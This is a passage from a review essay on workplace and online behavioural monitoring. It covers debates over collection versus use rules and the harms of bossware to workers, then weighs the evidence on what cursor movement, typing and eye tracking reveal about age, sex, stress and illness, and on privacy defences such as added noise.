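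Some critics object to companies holding the data even if they never misuse them. In *Why Collection Matters*, Brookman and Hans (2013) argue that people have a legitimate interest in whether companies collect their data. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) summarises a lecture in which Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines domination as one person's ability to interfere in another's affairs. An employer with years of traces has more of that ability, even if it never opens the files. Holding traces also creates practical dangers, because thieves can steal them and courts can order a company to hand them over.

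Supporters of use rules can answer Hoofnagle by proposing that the government decide which uses to forbid. O'Reilly's article cites US laws that restrict how credit data is used and bar health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic data. But the genetic data law also generally forbids employers to request or buy the information, so even this example of use regulation relies partly on limiting collection.

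Audits could make hidden uses easier to find. An auditor would need to see the models, the labels used to train them, records of who consulted the results, and the decisions that followed. Inspecting the stored traces would not be enough, because they look the same however the company uses them. Auditors would also need material that companies often regard as trade secrets, which Wachter and Mittelstadt expect to be an obstacle to their own proposal.

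Limits on access reduce the need to catch companies misusing data afterwards. A stress app, for example, could analyse typing on the worker's own computer, show the result only to the worker and then delete the typing data, leaving the employer nothing to reuse. This would also satisfy many people who want to protect raw data, because it restricts what the employer collects but still allows the stress analysis.

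Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the violations that nobody discovers. Suppose a company gains $1 million from a forbidden use and regulators catch one case in twenty. The fine would have to exceed $20 million before the company could expect to lose money, leaving aside any damage to its reputation. Complaints from individuals are unlikely to raise the detection rate much, because few people know what a company has inferred about them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* criticises privacy laws that rely on people to assert their own rights, and calls for more effective public enforcement.

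### Where the two views part

Few people on either side want only one kind of rule, but the two sides disagree about which kind should provide the main protection. Wachter and Mittelstadt still say that companies should never collect sensitive personal data without explicit consent, while Kröger, Lutz and Müller want stronger regulation of eye tracking without stopping it.

Part of that disagreement concerns how revealing each kind of data is. There is a strong case for not keeping a trace that reveals someone's home, religion and medical appointments to anyone who looks, because one broken promise can do lasting damage. If a trace supports only weak guesses about a person, banning its collection would sacrifice real benefits to prevent inferences that mostly fail, and rules could instead focus on the decisions that companies base on those guesses. Solove's argument is strongest if most data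 are highly revealing, but so is the argument for limiting collection, because most stored traces would then be dangerous in the wrong hands.

The other disagreement is about whether limits on use hold once a company has the data. People who trust auditors to find forbidden uses and regulators to punish them can accept a good deal of collection for its benefits, but those who expect companies to start using the data for other purposes will want them to delete it early or never receive it, even if some useful services are lost. A well-drafted rule cannot settle this by itself, since much depends on how often companies and employers keep to their announced purposes when they could gain by changing them.

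## The case that monitoring workers does harm even when the inference is wrong

Labour researchers and worker organisations care more about who holds the data than about how much it reveals. If office software wrongly classes an employee as idle, the employee may lose a bonus or a job, because the employer can act on the score whether or not it is right. By comparison, a shopper may see a few odd advertisements after a website wrongly classes them as anxious.

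*When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Employment Law Project, a US advocacy group, argues that monitoring harms workers even when the inferences drawn from it are wrong. "Bossware" is critics' name for software that monitors and manages workers. *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a white paper from two other advocacy groups, focuses on employers who use worker data against unions. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) studies emotion AI, software meant to detect people's feelings, and argues that some of its harms would remain even if it were accurate and unbiased.

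In a 2024 survey described by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), 69% of US workers reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, and 37% said their employer tracked their productivity.

### Why workers cannot easily refuse

Workers who need the wage cannot easily refuse when an employer asks them to agree to monitoring. Frerick and colleagues point out that agreement was probably a condition of getting the job. US employers can also generally dismiss workers without giving a reason, including those who try to avoid the monitoring.

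For *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues asked 15 people from 10 organisations, including software developers, designers and a union organiser, to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their own wellbeing. In the scenario, using the app was optional, but managers encouraged it.

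Even with a clearer consent form and a meeting with the manager, participants still doubted that workers could refuse freely, because workers depend on employers for their living and, in the United States, often for health insurance. One participant said raising objections at such a meeting would be like "outing yourself as someone with concerns". The employer therefore learns something about a worker who refuses, even if the sensors never record anything. Another participant thought it would be fine to offer the app to all staff, and coercive only if managers singled people out. Fifteen people discussing an imaginary app can explain how the pressure works, but not how common it is.

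This argument holds however accurate the app is, but it also applies to night shifts, uniforms and most other things an employer requires, many of which are acceptable. It shows that a worker's signature is a weak justification for monitoring. Whether the monitoring does harm depends on what the employer does with the results.

### Acting on a bad measure

A measure is valid if it captures what its users think it captures. A log can record every cursor movement correctly and still be an invalid measure of work, because someone reading a contract or talking to a customer barely moves the cursor.

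For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers about a system that times the gaps between barcode scans. The workers said that conveyor breakdowns counted against them and that they had to explain gaps of more than a few minutes. One said that more than two hours of unexplained gaps meant instant dismissal. These are the workers' accounts rather than Amazon's, but a timer does record the same gap whether the worker is slow or the conveyor is broken.

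People also change how they work to suit the measure. Some of the workers printed the barcodes for several items and shelves and scanned them all in one place. Others logged out to get rid of a slow route, which the system then gave to someone else. This raises a worker's score without necessarily shipping more goods, and it makes colleagues who follow the procedure look slow. The measure becomes less valid once pay or discipline depends on it. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), Sum, Shi and Fox see it as a sign of how little power workers have that they rely on individual tactics such as confusing the system, working slowly on purpose or quitting.

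For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers, six of whom knew that their employers had used emotion AI on them. They found that workers may act out the feelings their employer expects, and may also do so to keep their real feelings private. This acting takes effort even if the software cannot read feelings, because people respond to what they believe it can do. The US National Labor Relations Board made a similar point about unions in a 1996 case that Frerick and colleagues cite, saying that a video camera had the same chilling effect on workers whether or not it held a tape.

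### Workers whose traces look unusual

A system that compares everyone with a typical worker is likely to make more mistakes about people who are not typical. Someone with arthritis may pause longer between keys, and a tremor can make the cursor's path crooked. One neurodivergent participant told Chowdhary and colleagues that tools like Amellio often did not work for them, because their distractibility might look completely different from other people's.

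An average error rate can hide how unevenly the errors fall on different groups. Suppose software wrongly flags 5% of 900 workers who type in the usual way and 40% of 100 workers whose disability affects their typing. A manager might find the total of 85 people, or 8.5% of the staff, tolerable, but 40 of them come from the tenth of the workforce with a disability that affects their typing.

Those numbers are invented, and the argument rests mostly on workers' testimony and reasoning about how models fail, rather than on measured error rates. There is better evidence about who is monitored. Allwork.Space's *Black workers are most likely to be targeted by workplace surveillance* (2025) summarises a report which found that Black workers, people under 30 and people over 60 were more likely to have heavily monitored jobs. Even if a system made mistakes at the same rate for everyone, those groups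 would be subject to more of them.

An employer can calculate an error rate for disabled workers only if it knows who they are, and some of them don't want it to know. Another of Chowdhary and colleagues' participants did not want Amellio to reveal to their manager that they were autistic. An outside auditor could calculate the rate without giving the employer any names.

Workers could correct some errors themselves if they saw their scores, but NELP says employers often use these tools without transparency or any recourse for people they have wronged. The warehouse workers knew about many of the errors in their records, but they had to persuade a manager to correct them. Some told Cheon and Erickson that it helped to be on good terms with that manager.

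### What a better model would change

Accuracy matters because many of these harms come from error. A valid measure would not blame a worker for a broken conveyor. If it were equally valid for disabled and older workers, it would also remove much of the unfairness between groups. But labour researchers can fairly claim that an inaccurate model can still harm workers if their employer trusts it, and that some harms would get worse if the model improved.

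One of those harms is discipline for small offences. Tung and colleagues say that monitoring lets employers catch infractions that a human manager would probably have missed, and add up minor ones automatically. Most people break a small rule now and then, so a complete and accurate log gives an employer a reason to punish almost anyone. Frerick and colleagues fear that employers will search such logs for something to use against union organisers. A worker punished this way would struggle to prove the real motive, because the log would be accurate.

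Better models would also expose things that workers have chosen not to disclose. If a poor test for depression became accurate, it would reveal an illness that an employer could previously do little more than guess at. An employer might not need a model to learn of a pregnancy if a work phone recorded visits to an antenatal clinic.

A more accurate model can harm more union supporters even if it harms fewer workers overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are supporters, and the employer uses the 70% model described earlier to look for them. It would find 70 supporters and wrongly flag 270 other people. A model that was right about 95% of each group would find 95 supporters and wrongly flag 45 others. If the employer punished everyone flagged, the better model would hurt 140 people instead of 340, but only five supporters would escape, instead of 30. The employer would also have more reason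 to act, because about two-thirds of the people flagged would be supporters, instead of about a fifth.

An employer may not need to identify individuals. Frerick and colleagues cite reports that Whole Foods, the Amazon-owned grocery chain, mapped which of its stores were likely to unionise, using more than two dozen measures such as staff turnover and distance from a union office. A weak model can help an employer decide which stores to focus on, just as it helps an advertiser. The measures named in those reports are not passive behavioural data, so the case shows that employers want such predictions, but not that cursor or typing traces could supply them.

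### Why employers monitor

Employers' best reasons for monitoring workers are security and legal duties, which have little to do with guessing at personality or mood. In *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) accept that monitoring can go too far, but argue that organisations need some of it to guard against insider threats, meaning people with authorised access who damage or leak a company's property, on purpose or by mistake. They cite a finding by DTEX, which sells software for detecting such threats, that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. Organisations also monitor to meet legal duties. A hospital that cannot show who opened a patient's file, for example, may be unable to explain a leak to the patient or a regulator.

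An employer that pays by the hour has a fair interest in recording the hours people work, and the same record can help a worker claim unpaid overtime. Monitoring can also protect people, as when an alarm wakes a drowsy lorry driver. Briefly's *Digital surveillance may increase worker anxiety, injuries*, a summary of a US Government Accountability Office report, says that monitoring can warn workers of health problems and make them feel safer, but that the pressure to meet targets can increase anxiety and the risk of injury.

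Records may also be fairer than the judgement they replace, since a manager may favour friends or overlook a quiet employee who gets more done. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) notes that some workers value the apparent objectivity of automated systems, although many feel they have less control. Some of the people Corvite and colleagues surveyed hoped that even emotion AI might reduce bias. A flaw in a measure is therefore not enough reason to reject it, because the manager's impression could be worse.

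Critics can reply that most of these aims need much less data than employers can collect. An employer needs a log of who opened the file to investigate a leak, and start and finish times to pay for hours, but doesn't need key timings or a stress score for either. A drowsiness alarm can sound in the cab without reporting the driver to a manager. Records are also not much fairer than a manager's impressions if managers decide whose errors to correct, as they did in the warehouses.

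Base rates weaken the security argument for watching everyone. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 employees are stealing data, and its software catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The security team would have to investigate about 500 innocent people along with the 9 thieves. Gelman and colleagues themselves warn that too many alerts can hide the ones that matter, and recommend more focused monitoring. If DTEX's figure is right, 150 of every 1,000 employees who are about to leave steal data, and the same software would catch 135 of them while wrongly flagging about 43 others.

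Employers can also give up some of their power. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) that many employers are open about their tools and let employee boards review how the tools are used. Two-fifths of the union members surveyed for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reported contract terms on such tools, though most US workers have no union. If unequal power is the main problem, bargaining is a more direct remedy than a better model, because it lets workers refuse monitoring as a group, which few could do individually.

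### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If monitoring does not raise output, employers lose one of their main reasons for it. Cornelius König, a psychologist who reviewed the research, found little to suggest that it improves performance, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). A good test would introduce monitoring in randomly chosen teams and compare their output with that of the other teams. The researchers would have to measure output independently of the monitoring software, such as by counting orders that arrived correctly, or else workers' tricks to fool the software would look like higher productivity. Testing the claim that monitoring improves security would require separate evidence of how many thefts or leaks it prevents.

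To measure effects on stress and trust, researchers would need to survey the same workers before and after monitoring begins, and keep the answers from the employer. They would also need to follow workers who quit, since those harmed most may leave first. An experiment could test the central claim directly by varying how accurate the scores are and, separately, whether managers can use them to decide pay. If stress rose when managers could use the scores this way but hardly changed with accuracy, the result would strongly support the labour researchers' view.

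It remains unclear whether employers and software companies keep to the limits they announce. Gelman and colleagues describe how Barclays, the British bank, introduced software that gave managers anonymous data and later extended it to track individuals. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports 121 instances of nine monitoring platforms sending worker data to outside companies. Audits could show how common such practices are, and so how far workers can rely on rules about how their data is used.

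## What cursor movement and typing reveal

Cursor movement and typing are among the easiest data for a website or an employer to collect, but they reveal less than some well-known claims suggest. A few seconds of cursor movement give a weak clue to a person's age and a weaker one to their sex. Typing also gives a weak clue to sex. Controlled studies disagree about whether these data reveal stress, and models built on data from real office work did little better than guessing when tested on new people. Diseases that affect the hand are much easier to detect, although the most accurate results come from clicking tests that patients take deliberately.

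### Age and sex

Leiva and colleagues tested what a website could infer about a first-time visitor. They paid online workers to look for a present on a copy of a Google results page, using a mouse rather than a touchpad. A script added to the page logged the cursor's position every 150 milliseconds until the person clicked on something. After excluding people who barely moved the mouse or did not give their age or sex, they had 1,467 sessions, one per person. An average session contained 25 cursor positions, or about four seconds of movement.

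The researchers used a small recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. The model took five lines of code and used only the cursor's positions and times. They trained it on 90% of the people and tested it on the other 10%, about 147. It reached an AUC of 0.712 for distinguishing people aged 18–35 from those aged 36–66, and 0.650 for distinguishing men from women.

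Those scores are clearly above 0.5, but the gain in accuracy is modest. The model put 67.3% of people in the right age group, compared with 55.4% for always answering "under 36". It was right about sex for 64.6%, compared with 59.2% for always answering "man". The gap for sex is about eight people in a test of that size and was not statistically significant, although the model beat simple guessing on the other measures, including AUC.

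Age is probably easier to infer because it changes how people move. Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues (2019), in *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection*, collected mouse movements from 229,017 online volunteers and found that people moved to a target most efficiently in their late teens. The reasons for differences between men and women are less clear. Leiva and colleagues cite research that attributes them either to how people handle the mouse or to how they process what they see. Their age test was coarse and did not show whether a model could distinguish a visitor of 20 from one of 34. Nor did it show whether a model could recognise a child, since the youngest participants were 18.

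Earlier studies had reported higher scores with the random forest, an older method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Leiva and colleagues rebuilt it by calculating 170 features, such as speed, acceleration and angle, and keeping 52 after removing those that largely repeated one another. On their data, the method scored an AUC of 0.528 for age and 0.489 for sex, no better than guessing.

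They suggest several reasons why the earlier scores did not hold up. Yamauchi and colleagues had recorded each person several times and shuffled the recordings between training and testing, so their model could have scored well by recognising individuals. Pentel's results may have had the same flaw, and Pentel used keystrokes and questionnaires as well as cursor data. Kratky and colleagues used different people for training and testing, but could not check the ages and sexes of the online shoppers they studied, and warned that their results were probably too optimistic.

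The new test was also harder. Kratky and colleagues had several days of data on each shopper, and the older features may need more than four seconds of movement to work. The failed re-test is therefore good evidence that the earlier scores don't apply to a single short visit, but weaker evidence that they don't apply to a shop whose customers return every week.

The best comparison for typing is the August 2026 audit by Khan and colleagues, whose classifiers guessed sex from the outputs of login models. Each output is an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar each time the same person types and different for anyone else. Across two login models and three datasets, one of them recorded on touchscreens, the classifiers were right 61% to 69% of the time. The table gives the better result for each dataset, along with the cursor results.

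| Attribute and trace | Correct guesses | Share of the larger group | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, cursor | 67.3% | 55.4% | 11.9 |
| Sex, cursor | 64.6% | 59.2% | 5.4 |
| Sex, touchscreen (FETA dataset) | 61.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 |
| Sex, typing (KeyRecs dataset) | 69.1% | 60.6% | 8.5 |
| Sex, typing (IKDD dataset) | 67.1% | 53.7% | 13.4 |

Accuracy is highest on KeyRecs, but the gain is larger on IKDD, where the numbers of men and women were closer to equal. For the three login datasets, the comparison assumes that the people in the test had the same proportions of men and women as the whole dataset.

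Even these gains are probably slightly overstated. Khan and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier each time and reported the best result, which tends to be partly due to chance. The KeyRecs test also seems to have had only 42 cases, since all the percentages for that dataset are multiples of 1/42, so the gain of 8.5 points amounts to three or four more correct answers. Typing still probably contains some information about sex, because both login models were more accurate on all three datasets than always guessing the larger group would have been.

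Anyone who treated one of these guesses as a fact about a particular visitor would be wrong about one person in three.

### Stress

A theory that van Gemmert and van Galen set out in 1997 gives good reason to expect stress to affect cursor movement. The signals that steer the hand always contain some random variation, known as neuromotor noise, and the theory holds that stress from time pressure or multitasking adds to it. People under stress would then have to slow down to stay accurate. If they moved quickly, they would drift off course more often and have to make more corrections.

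Stress may therefore make one person's cursor fast and jerky and another's slow and careful, so average speed may not reveal stress even if the theory is right. The theory also concerns movement in general, while in an office the cursor's movement depends on the task too. Editing a spreadsheet, for example, takes more small, precise movements than reading a report.

Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, review several early experiments on detecting stress from mouse movements, which gave mixed results. Sun and colleagues tested 49 people in a laboratory and found that their mouse movements showed signs of stiffer muscles under stress, although their bodies showed no difference in arousal. Another laboratory study reported an effect but had only 18 participants. A third, with 53 participants, compared 24 measures of mouse use and found no systematic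 difference. Freihaut and colleagues also note that many pilot projects never led to a larger study, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished.

Two much larger studies appeared three days apart in April 2021 and reached opposite conclusions.

*Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021) studied employees at work in a large European technology company. The researchers invited 496 employees to take part and analysed data from 70 of them over seven weeks. Twice a day, software recorded their mouse movements for 30 minutes and then asked how pleasant and how alert they felt. The researchers counted a report as stressed if the person felt both unpleasant and highly alert, which applied to 185 of the 1,829 reports (10.1%).

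Neither speed nor accuracy alone was associated with stress, but the combination was, as the theory predicts. Stress was more likely when someone moved faster and less accurately than average, with more changes of direction, or more slowly and more accurately, with fewer. The researchers estimated that a shift of one standard deviation in both speed and accuracy, in opposite directions, multiplied the odds of stress by 1.53. That would raise a 10% chance of being stressed to about 15%.

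Banholzer and colleagues found an association between mouse movements and stress, but they fitted their model to all the data and did not test whether it could predict the stress of someone new. The result also depended on how they defined stress. When they used alertness alone, pleasantness alone or a graded stress score, the association was no longer statistically significant. They also did not know what people were working on, so they could not rule out that a difficult task caused both the stress and the unusual movements. Their conclusion that the mouse can be used to infer work stress goes further than the study shows.

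Freihaut and colleagues avoided the problem of different tasks by running an experiment in which everyone did the same four mouse tasks: clicking on circles, dragging them into a box, moving a slider and following a moving circle. They randomly assigned 994 people in Germany, who took part online with their own computers, to a high-stress or a low-stress group. The high-stress group was told that the tasks measured an aspect of intelligence and, before each mouse task, had to count squares among many similar shapes under time pressure. The low-stress group was given a more reassuring explanation and had fewer shapes to count.

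The researchers made 59 comparisons between the groups, and only one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also trained 24 models to identify a person's group. The best was right 59% of the time, compared with about 52% for always naming the larger group. Models for predicting how pleasant or how tense people felt did no better than always giving the average answer. The same methods distinguished the clicking task from the dragging task with 100% accuracy, so there was nothing obviously wrong with the recordings.

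The experiment's main weakness is that it didn't make people very stressed. On a scale from 0 to 4, the high-stress group rated their stress at 1.03 on average and the low-stress group at 0.89. A frightening deadline might affect hand movements more than a counting task does. Still, with almost a thousand people, Freihaut and colleagues had a good chance of finding any effect large enough to be useful at that level of stress. They recommended that future studies follow the same people for longer, since a change in someone's usual behaviour might be easier to detect than a difference between people.

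The next well-known result was positive again. For *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* (2023), Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues recorded the mouse use, typing and heartbeats of 90 people in a simulated group office. ETH Zurich presented this study as a way to help employees notice stress. The models classified stress into three levels, and the best model, which used mouse and keyboard data, had an average F1 score of 0.625. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

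Mouse and keyboard data did better than heart data, and in the news report *Swiss researchers use typing, mouse clicks to detect office stress* (2023), Naegelin said they seemed to be "a better predictor" than heart rate of how stressed people feel in an office. But a method can beat heart rate and still be inaccurate. How good a score of 0.625 is depends on how common each level of stress was. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. This fairly tests how well the method would work on new employees only if all of a person's recordings stay in the same part.

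Most of the same team then tried the idea in real office work. Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2025), in *One does not fit all*, followed 36 office employees for eight weeks, collecting mouse, keyboard and heart data along with the employees' own stress ratings. They trained general models on some employees' data and tested how well these estimated the stress of an employee left out of the training. They also trained personal models on one employee's data and tested them on other periods from the same person.

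The general model's rankings barely agreed with the employees' ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.078, or 0.096 when the model also used changes in the measurements over time. Personal models based on mouse and keyboard data averaged 0.188. Choosing the best combination of algorithm and features for the personal models gave the highest average, 0.296.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 0.6% for the general model (0.078) and about 9% for the best personal models (0.296). If the scores follow a bell curve, the general model would put two stress reports in the right order about 53% of the time, and the best personal models about 60%. The 0.296 is probably somewhat too high for mouse and keyboard data, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations and may have included heart data in some of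 them.

*One does not fit all* is the most relevant of these studies to an employer or a website, because it studied ordinary work and tested models on people outside the training data. It had only 36 participants, so the figures could change in a larger study, but a general model would have to improve enormously before anyone could learn much about an individual from its output. Prediction is easier in the laboratory partly because everyone does similar work on similar equipment, and the researchers decide when the pressure starts.

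The gap between general and personal models fits the theory fairly well. If stress makes some people faster and others slower, a model trained on many people will learn a pattern that suits few of them, while a personal model can learn whether stress tends to speed up or slow down a particular person.

Training a model to detect stress from one person's own data requires that person's cooperation, because they have to report their stress repeatedly for weeks to provide enough labels. A website can't get those reports from a passing visitor, and an employer could not easily get them without the worker noticing. A wellbeing app could, because it asks people how they feel and may record how they type. Anyone worried about stress detection at work therefore has more reason to worry about what such an app sends to the employer than about secret analysis of cursor logs.

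### Illness and personality

Parkinson's disease causes tremor and slows movement, so it should affect the cursor much more than a bad day at work does. In *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018) looked for this effect in 18 months of records from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They had data on 31.3 million people who had searched for symptoms of the disease. Of these, 703 had also typed something like "just diagnosed with parkinsons", and the researchers treated them as patients.

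Their model reached an AUC of 0.94, far above any score for age, sex or stress. With only six months of data, this fell to 0.82. When they set the model to flag one in a thousand of the other searchers, it found 34.6% of the 703 patients.

Even such a low rate of false alarms produces many of them, because the number of searchers was huge. The model would flag about 243 of the patients and about 31,300 other people, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be right. That share is too low, because some of the others probably had Parkinson's without ever saying so in a search. The researchers' figure of 7 to 10 million patients worldwide implies that roughly one person in a thousand has the disease. If the same were true of the searchers, and the model worked equally well on everyone with the disease, about a quarter of its flags would be right.

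Besides cursor movement, the model used what people searched for, how often they repeated a search, and estimates of their age and sex. The two most informative features concerned repeated searches, and the next two concerned tremor in the cursor. People who have just been diagnosed are likely to search for their symptoms, so the model may partly have detected people reading about their illness. White and colleagues had no medical records to check the diagnoses, and say the model probably recognised existing disease rather than predicting it.

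A second test gives a better idea of what movement contributed. The researchers compared 309 people who had reported Parkinson's with 307 who had reported essential tremor, which also makes the hands shake. The model told them apart with an AUC of 0.92, and removing the features based on cursor movement and scrolling lowered the AUC more than removing any other group of features.

Two of the researchers later checked whether the tremor measurements were real. In *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, White and Horvitz (2019) had 1,000 people click on targets on a screen and report whether their hands shook. The cursor showed tremor for 49 of the 67 people who reported shaking (73.1%) and for 32 of the other 933 (3.4%). Of the 81 people whose cursors showed tremor, about 60% had reported it.

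That supports the measurement, but it doesn't replicate the detection of Parkinson's, because only 0.2% of the participants, or about two people, said they had the disease. Hands can also shake from fear, tiredness or alcohol withdrawal. In the search records, 14.3% of 19 million people showed at least one burst of cursor tremor within 17 days, far more than could plausibly have Parkinson's.

The most accurate results come from a test designed for patients. Gajos and colleagues asked people at a hospital to click on targets as they appeared, which usually took two or three minutes. The participants were 95 people with ataxia (a loss of coordination), 46 with parkinsonism (Parkinson's disease and similar conditions) and 29 healthy people. The software calculated 32 features of each person's movements and compared them with those of online volunteers of the same age.

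The model missed four of the 46 people with parkinsonism and wrongly flagged none of the healthy people. For ataxia, it missed seven of 95 people and wrongly flagged three of the 29 healthy people. It also identified 12 of 16 people with ataxia whose arms had seemed normal in a neurologist's examination, with one false alarm. That result matters for privacy as well as medicine, because it suggests mouse movements can sometimes reveal a problem that an examination of the arm does not.

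There are two reasons for caution about these figures. First, 29 healthy people are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. Even if none of the 29 were wrongly flagged, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, which would produce many false alarms in a population where few people are ill. Second, the healthy people were 26 years old on average, while those with parkinsonism were 66. Gajos and colleagues adjusted for age but accept that the adjustment may have been incomplete, making the results look too good. A comparison limited to people aged 37 or under is reassuring for ataxia, because the model missed three of 21 patients and wrongly flagged two of 26 healthy people.

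*Real-life ankle submovements and computer mouse use reflect patient-reported function* (Eklund, Ouillon and colleagues, 2023) tested the earlier models on new people without retraining them. Thirty-four people with ataxia and eight without it took the clicking test at home eight times over four weeks. The severity scores from the mouse test correlated strongly with those of neurologists (0.86 to 0.88) and hardly changed when people repeated the test. This is much better support than a model usually gets, although some of the same researchers were involved and most participants used a laptop and mouse supplied by the study. The test also measured the severity of a known illness, which is easier than detecting the illness in the general population.

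Other illnesses can affect the same movements. *Digital Remote Assessment of Motor and Speech Changes in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* used a mouse-clicking task with people who had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. At the start of the study, they did worse than healthy people on all eight selected features. A poor result could therefore point to any of several diseases, and software would need more information to tell them apart. On typing, White and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Adams of confirmed Parkinson's patients, in which typing patterns gave results similar to their own.

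In the clicking test, people must move to a target as soon as it appears, so their intended destination is known. On an ordinary web page, people stop to read, change their minds and choose their own targets, so not every website can run the test in secret. But a website could add a game or a check for bots that works much like the test, and visitors would have little reason to suspect it. Search engines can also collect months of movements from the same person and combine them with that person's searches about health.

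There is much less evidence that cursor movement reveals personality. Leiva and colleagues list personality traits among the things it can disclose, but their own experiments covered only age and sex. Banholzer and colleagues gave their 70 workers a personality questionnaire, but they used it to check that personality differences did not explain the link between movement and stress, not to predict personality from mouse movement. Neither study reports an error rate for predicting personality. Success in detecting Parkinson's is no reason to expect a low one, because extraversion does not directly move the hand as a tremor does.

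### Adding noise and removing traits

The simplest defence is to keep the raw recordings private. Banholzer and colleagues published processed measurements but withheld their recordings of employees' mouse movements, because the movements might identify someone or reveal a password entered on an on-screen keyboard. Withholding the recordings protects people from outsiders but not from whoever recorded them.

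Leiva and colleagues wrote a browser extension to give users some protection. After each real cursor position, it adds a false one a tiny random distance away, and it varies the timing. Adding noise of a quarter of a pixel was enough to make their model's predictions of both age and sex no better than guessing.

A quarter of a pixel is far too little to hide how a hand moves. The model probably failed because the extra points made the traces look unlike those it was trained on. If so, a company could get around the defence by training a new model on altered traces. Leiva and colleagues tested this. The retrained model's AUC for age fell from 0.712 to 0.607, so the noise removed about half of its advantage over guessing. For sex, the AUC fell only from 0.650 to 0.631, and the share of correct answers stayed at 64.6%.

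The researchers call their method a robust countermeasure. That description is fair for the original model but not for the retrained one, at least for inferring sex. They accept that others will probably find ways around it. The extension may still help against a company that buys a ready-made model and never updates it. More noise might hide more, but it would also make the traces easier to recognise as fake.

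Login systems need a different approach, because too much noise would stop them recognising their users. Khan and colleagues tested four methods that alter the embedding after the login model has produced it:

- Incremental variable elimination (IVE) removes the parts of the embedding most closely linked to sex.
- The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence, and the method based on it changes the embedding to weaken its link with sex.
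- The protected attribute suppression system (PASS) tries to hide sex while preserving how the embeddings are arranged.
- The adversarial encoder-decoder (AED) rebuilds the embedding while competing against a model that tries to guess sex from it.

They measured the loss in login accuracy with the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to reject the rightful user as often as it accepts an impostor. The table shows the results for BehaveFormer, one of the two login models. In each cell, the first figure is the equal error rate and the second is how often the classifier guessed sex correctly.

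| Method | FETA (touchscreen) | KeyRecs | IKDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% / 62% | 20% / 69% | 25% / 67% |
| PASS | 17% / 58% | 21% / 64% | 26% / 65% |
| AED | 16% / 50% | 20% / 62% | 28% / 61% |
| HSIC | 24% / 50% | 20% / 64% | 28% / 62% |
| IVE | 35% / 55% | 35% / 50% | 26% / 55% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that typing embeddings resist all four methods, which is broadly true, but the table contains two exceptions. On the touchscreen data, AED made guesses about sex no more accurate than a coin toss and raised the login error by less than one percentage point. On IKDD, IVE reduced the accuracy of the guesses almost to that of always guessing the more common sex, and raised the login error by less than two points. In most other cases, the method either left a good deal of information about sex or raised the login error much more.

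The exceptions did not hold for the other login model, Type2Branch. With AED on the touchscreen data, the classifier's success at guessing sex rose slightly, from 63% to 65%. On KeyRecs, IVE increased the login error from 22% to 38% without making sex any harder to guess. A company would therefore have to test a method on its own system before relying on it.

Voice was much easier to protect than typing. With one voice model, AED reduced correct guesses about sex from 86% to 52%, while the login error rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. According to Khan and colleagues, this is because the numbers that indicate sex in the voice embeddings are largely separate from those that identify the speaker, so a method can remove one set and keep the other. In typing, the same timings seem to contribute to both.

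The typing logins were also not very accurate to begin with. An error of 20% means the system lets in one impostor in five and locks out the rightful user just as often. That may be good enough for an extra check after a password, but not for replacing the password. It also leaves little room to give up accuracy for privacy.

Altering the embedding protects people only if the company deletes the key timings it was made from. Anyone who still has those timings can run them through an unaltered login model and guess the typist's sex from the result.

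## What eye and head movements reveal

Eye, head and hand movements are good evidence of a person's identity but much weaker evidence of their characteristics. Predictions of personality from everyday gaze are only slightly better than chance, and no trait has been predictable in every study. Claims about sexual interest and body weight rest on experiments in which researchers chose what to show people, and even those experiments often found small or contradictory effects.

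### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and use its reflection and the position of the pupil to work out where the person is looking. Software then divides the record into fixations, when the eye rests on one place, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. *Gaze3P* (Elfares, Reisert and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical length of 100 to 400 milliseconds for a fixation and 20 to 80 for a saccade. People take in most visual detail during fixations, so fixations show what holds their attention. Many trackers also record pupil size, which varies with mental effort, emotion and lighting.

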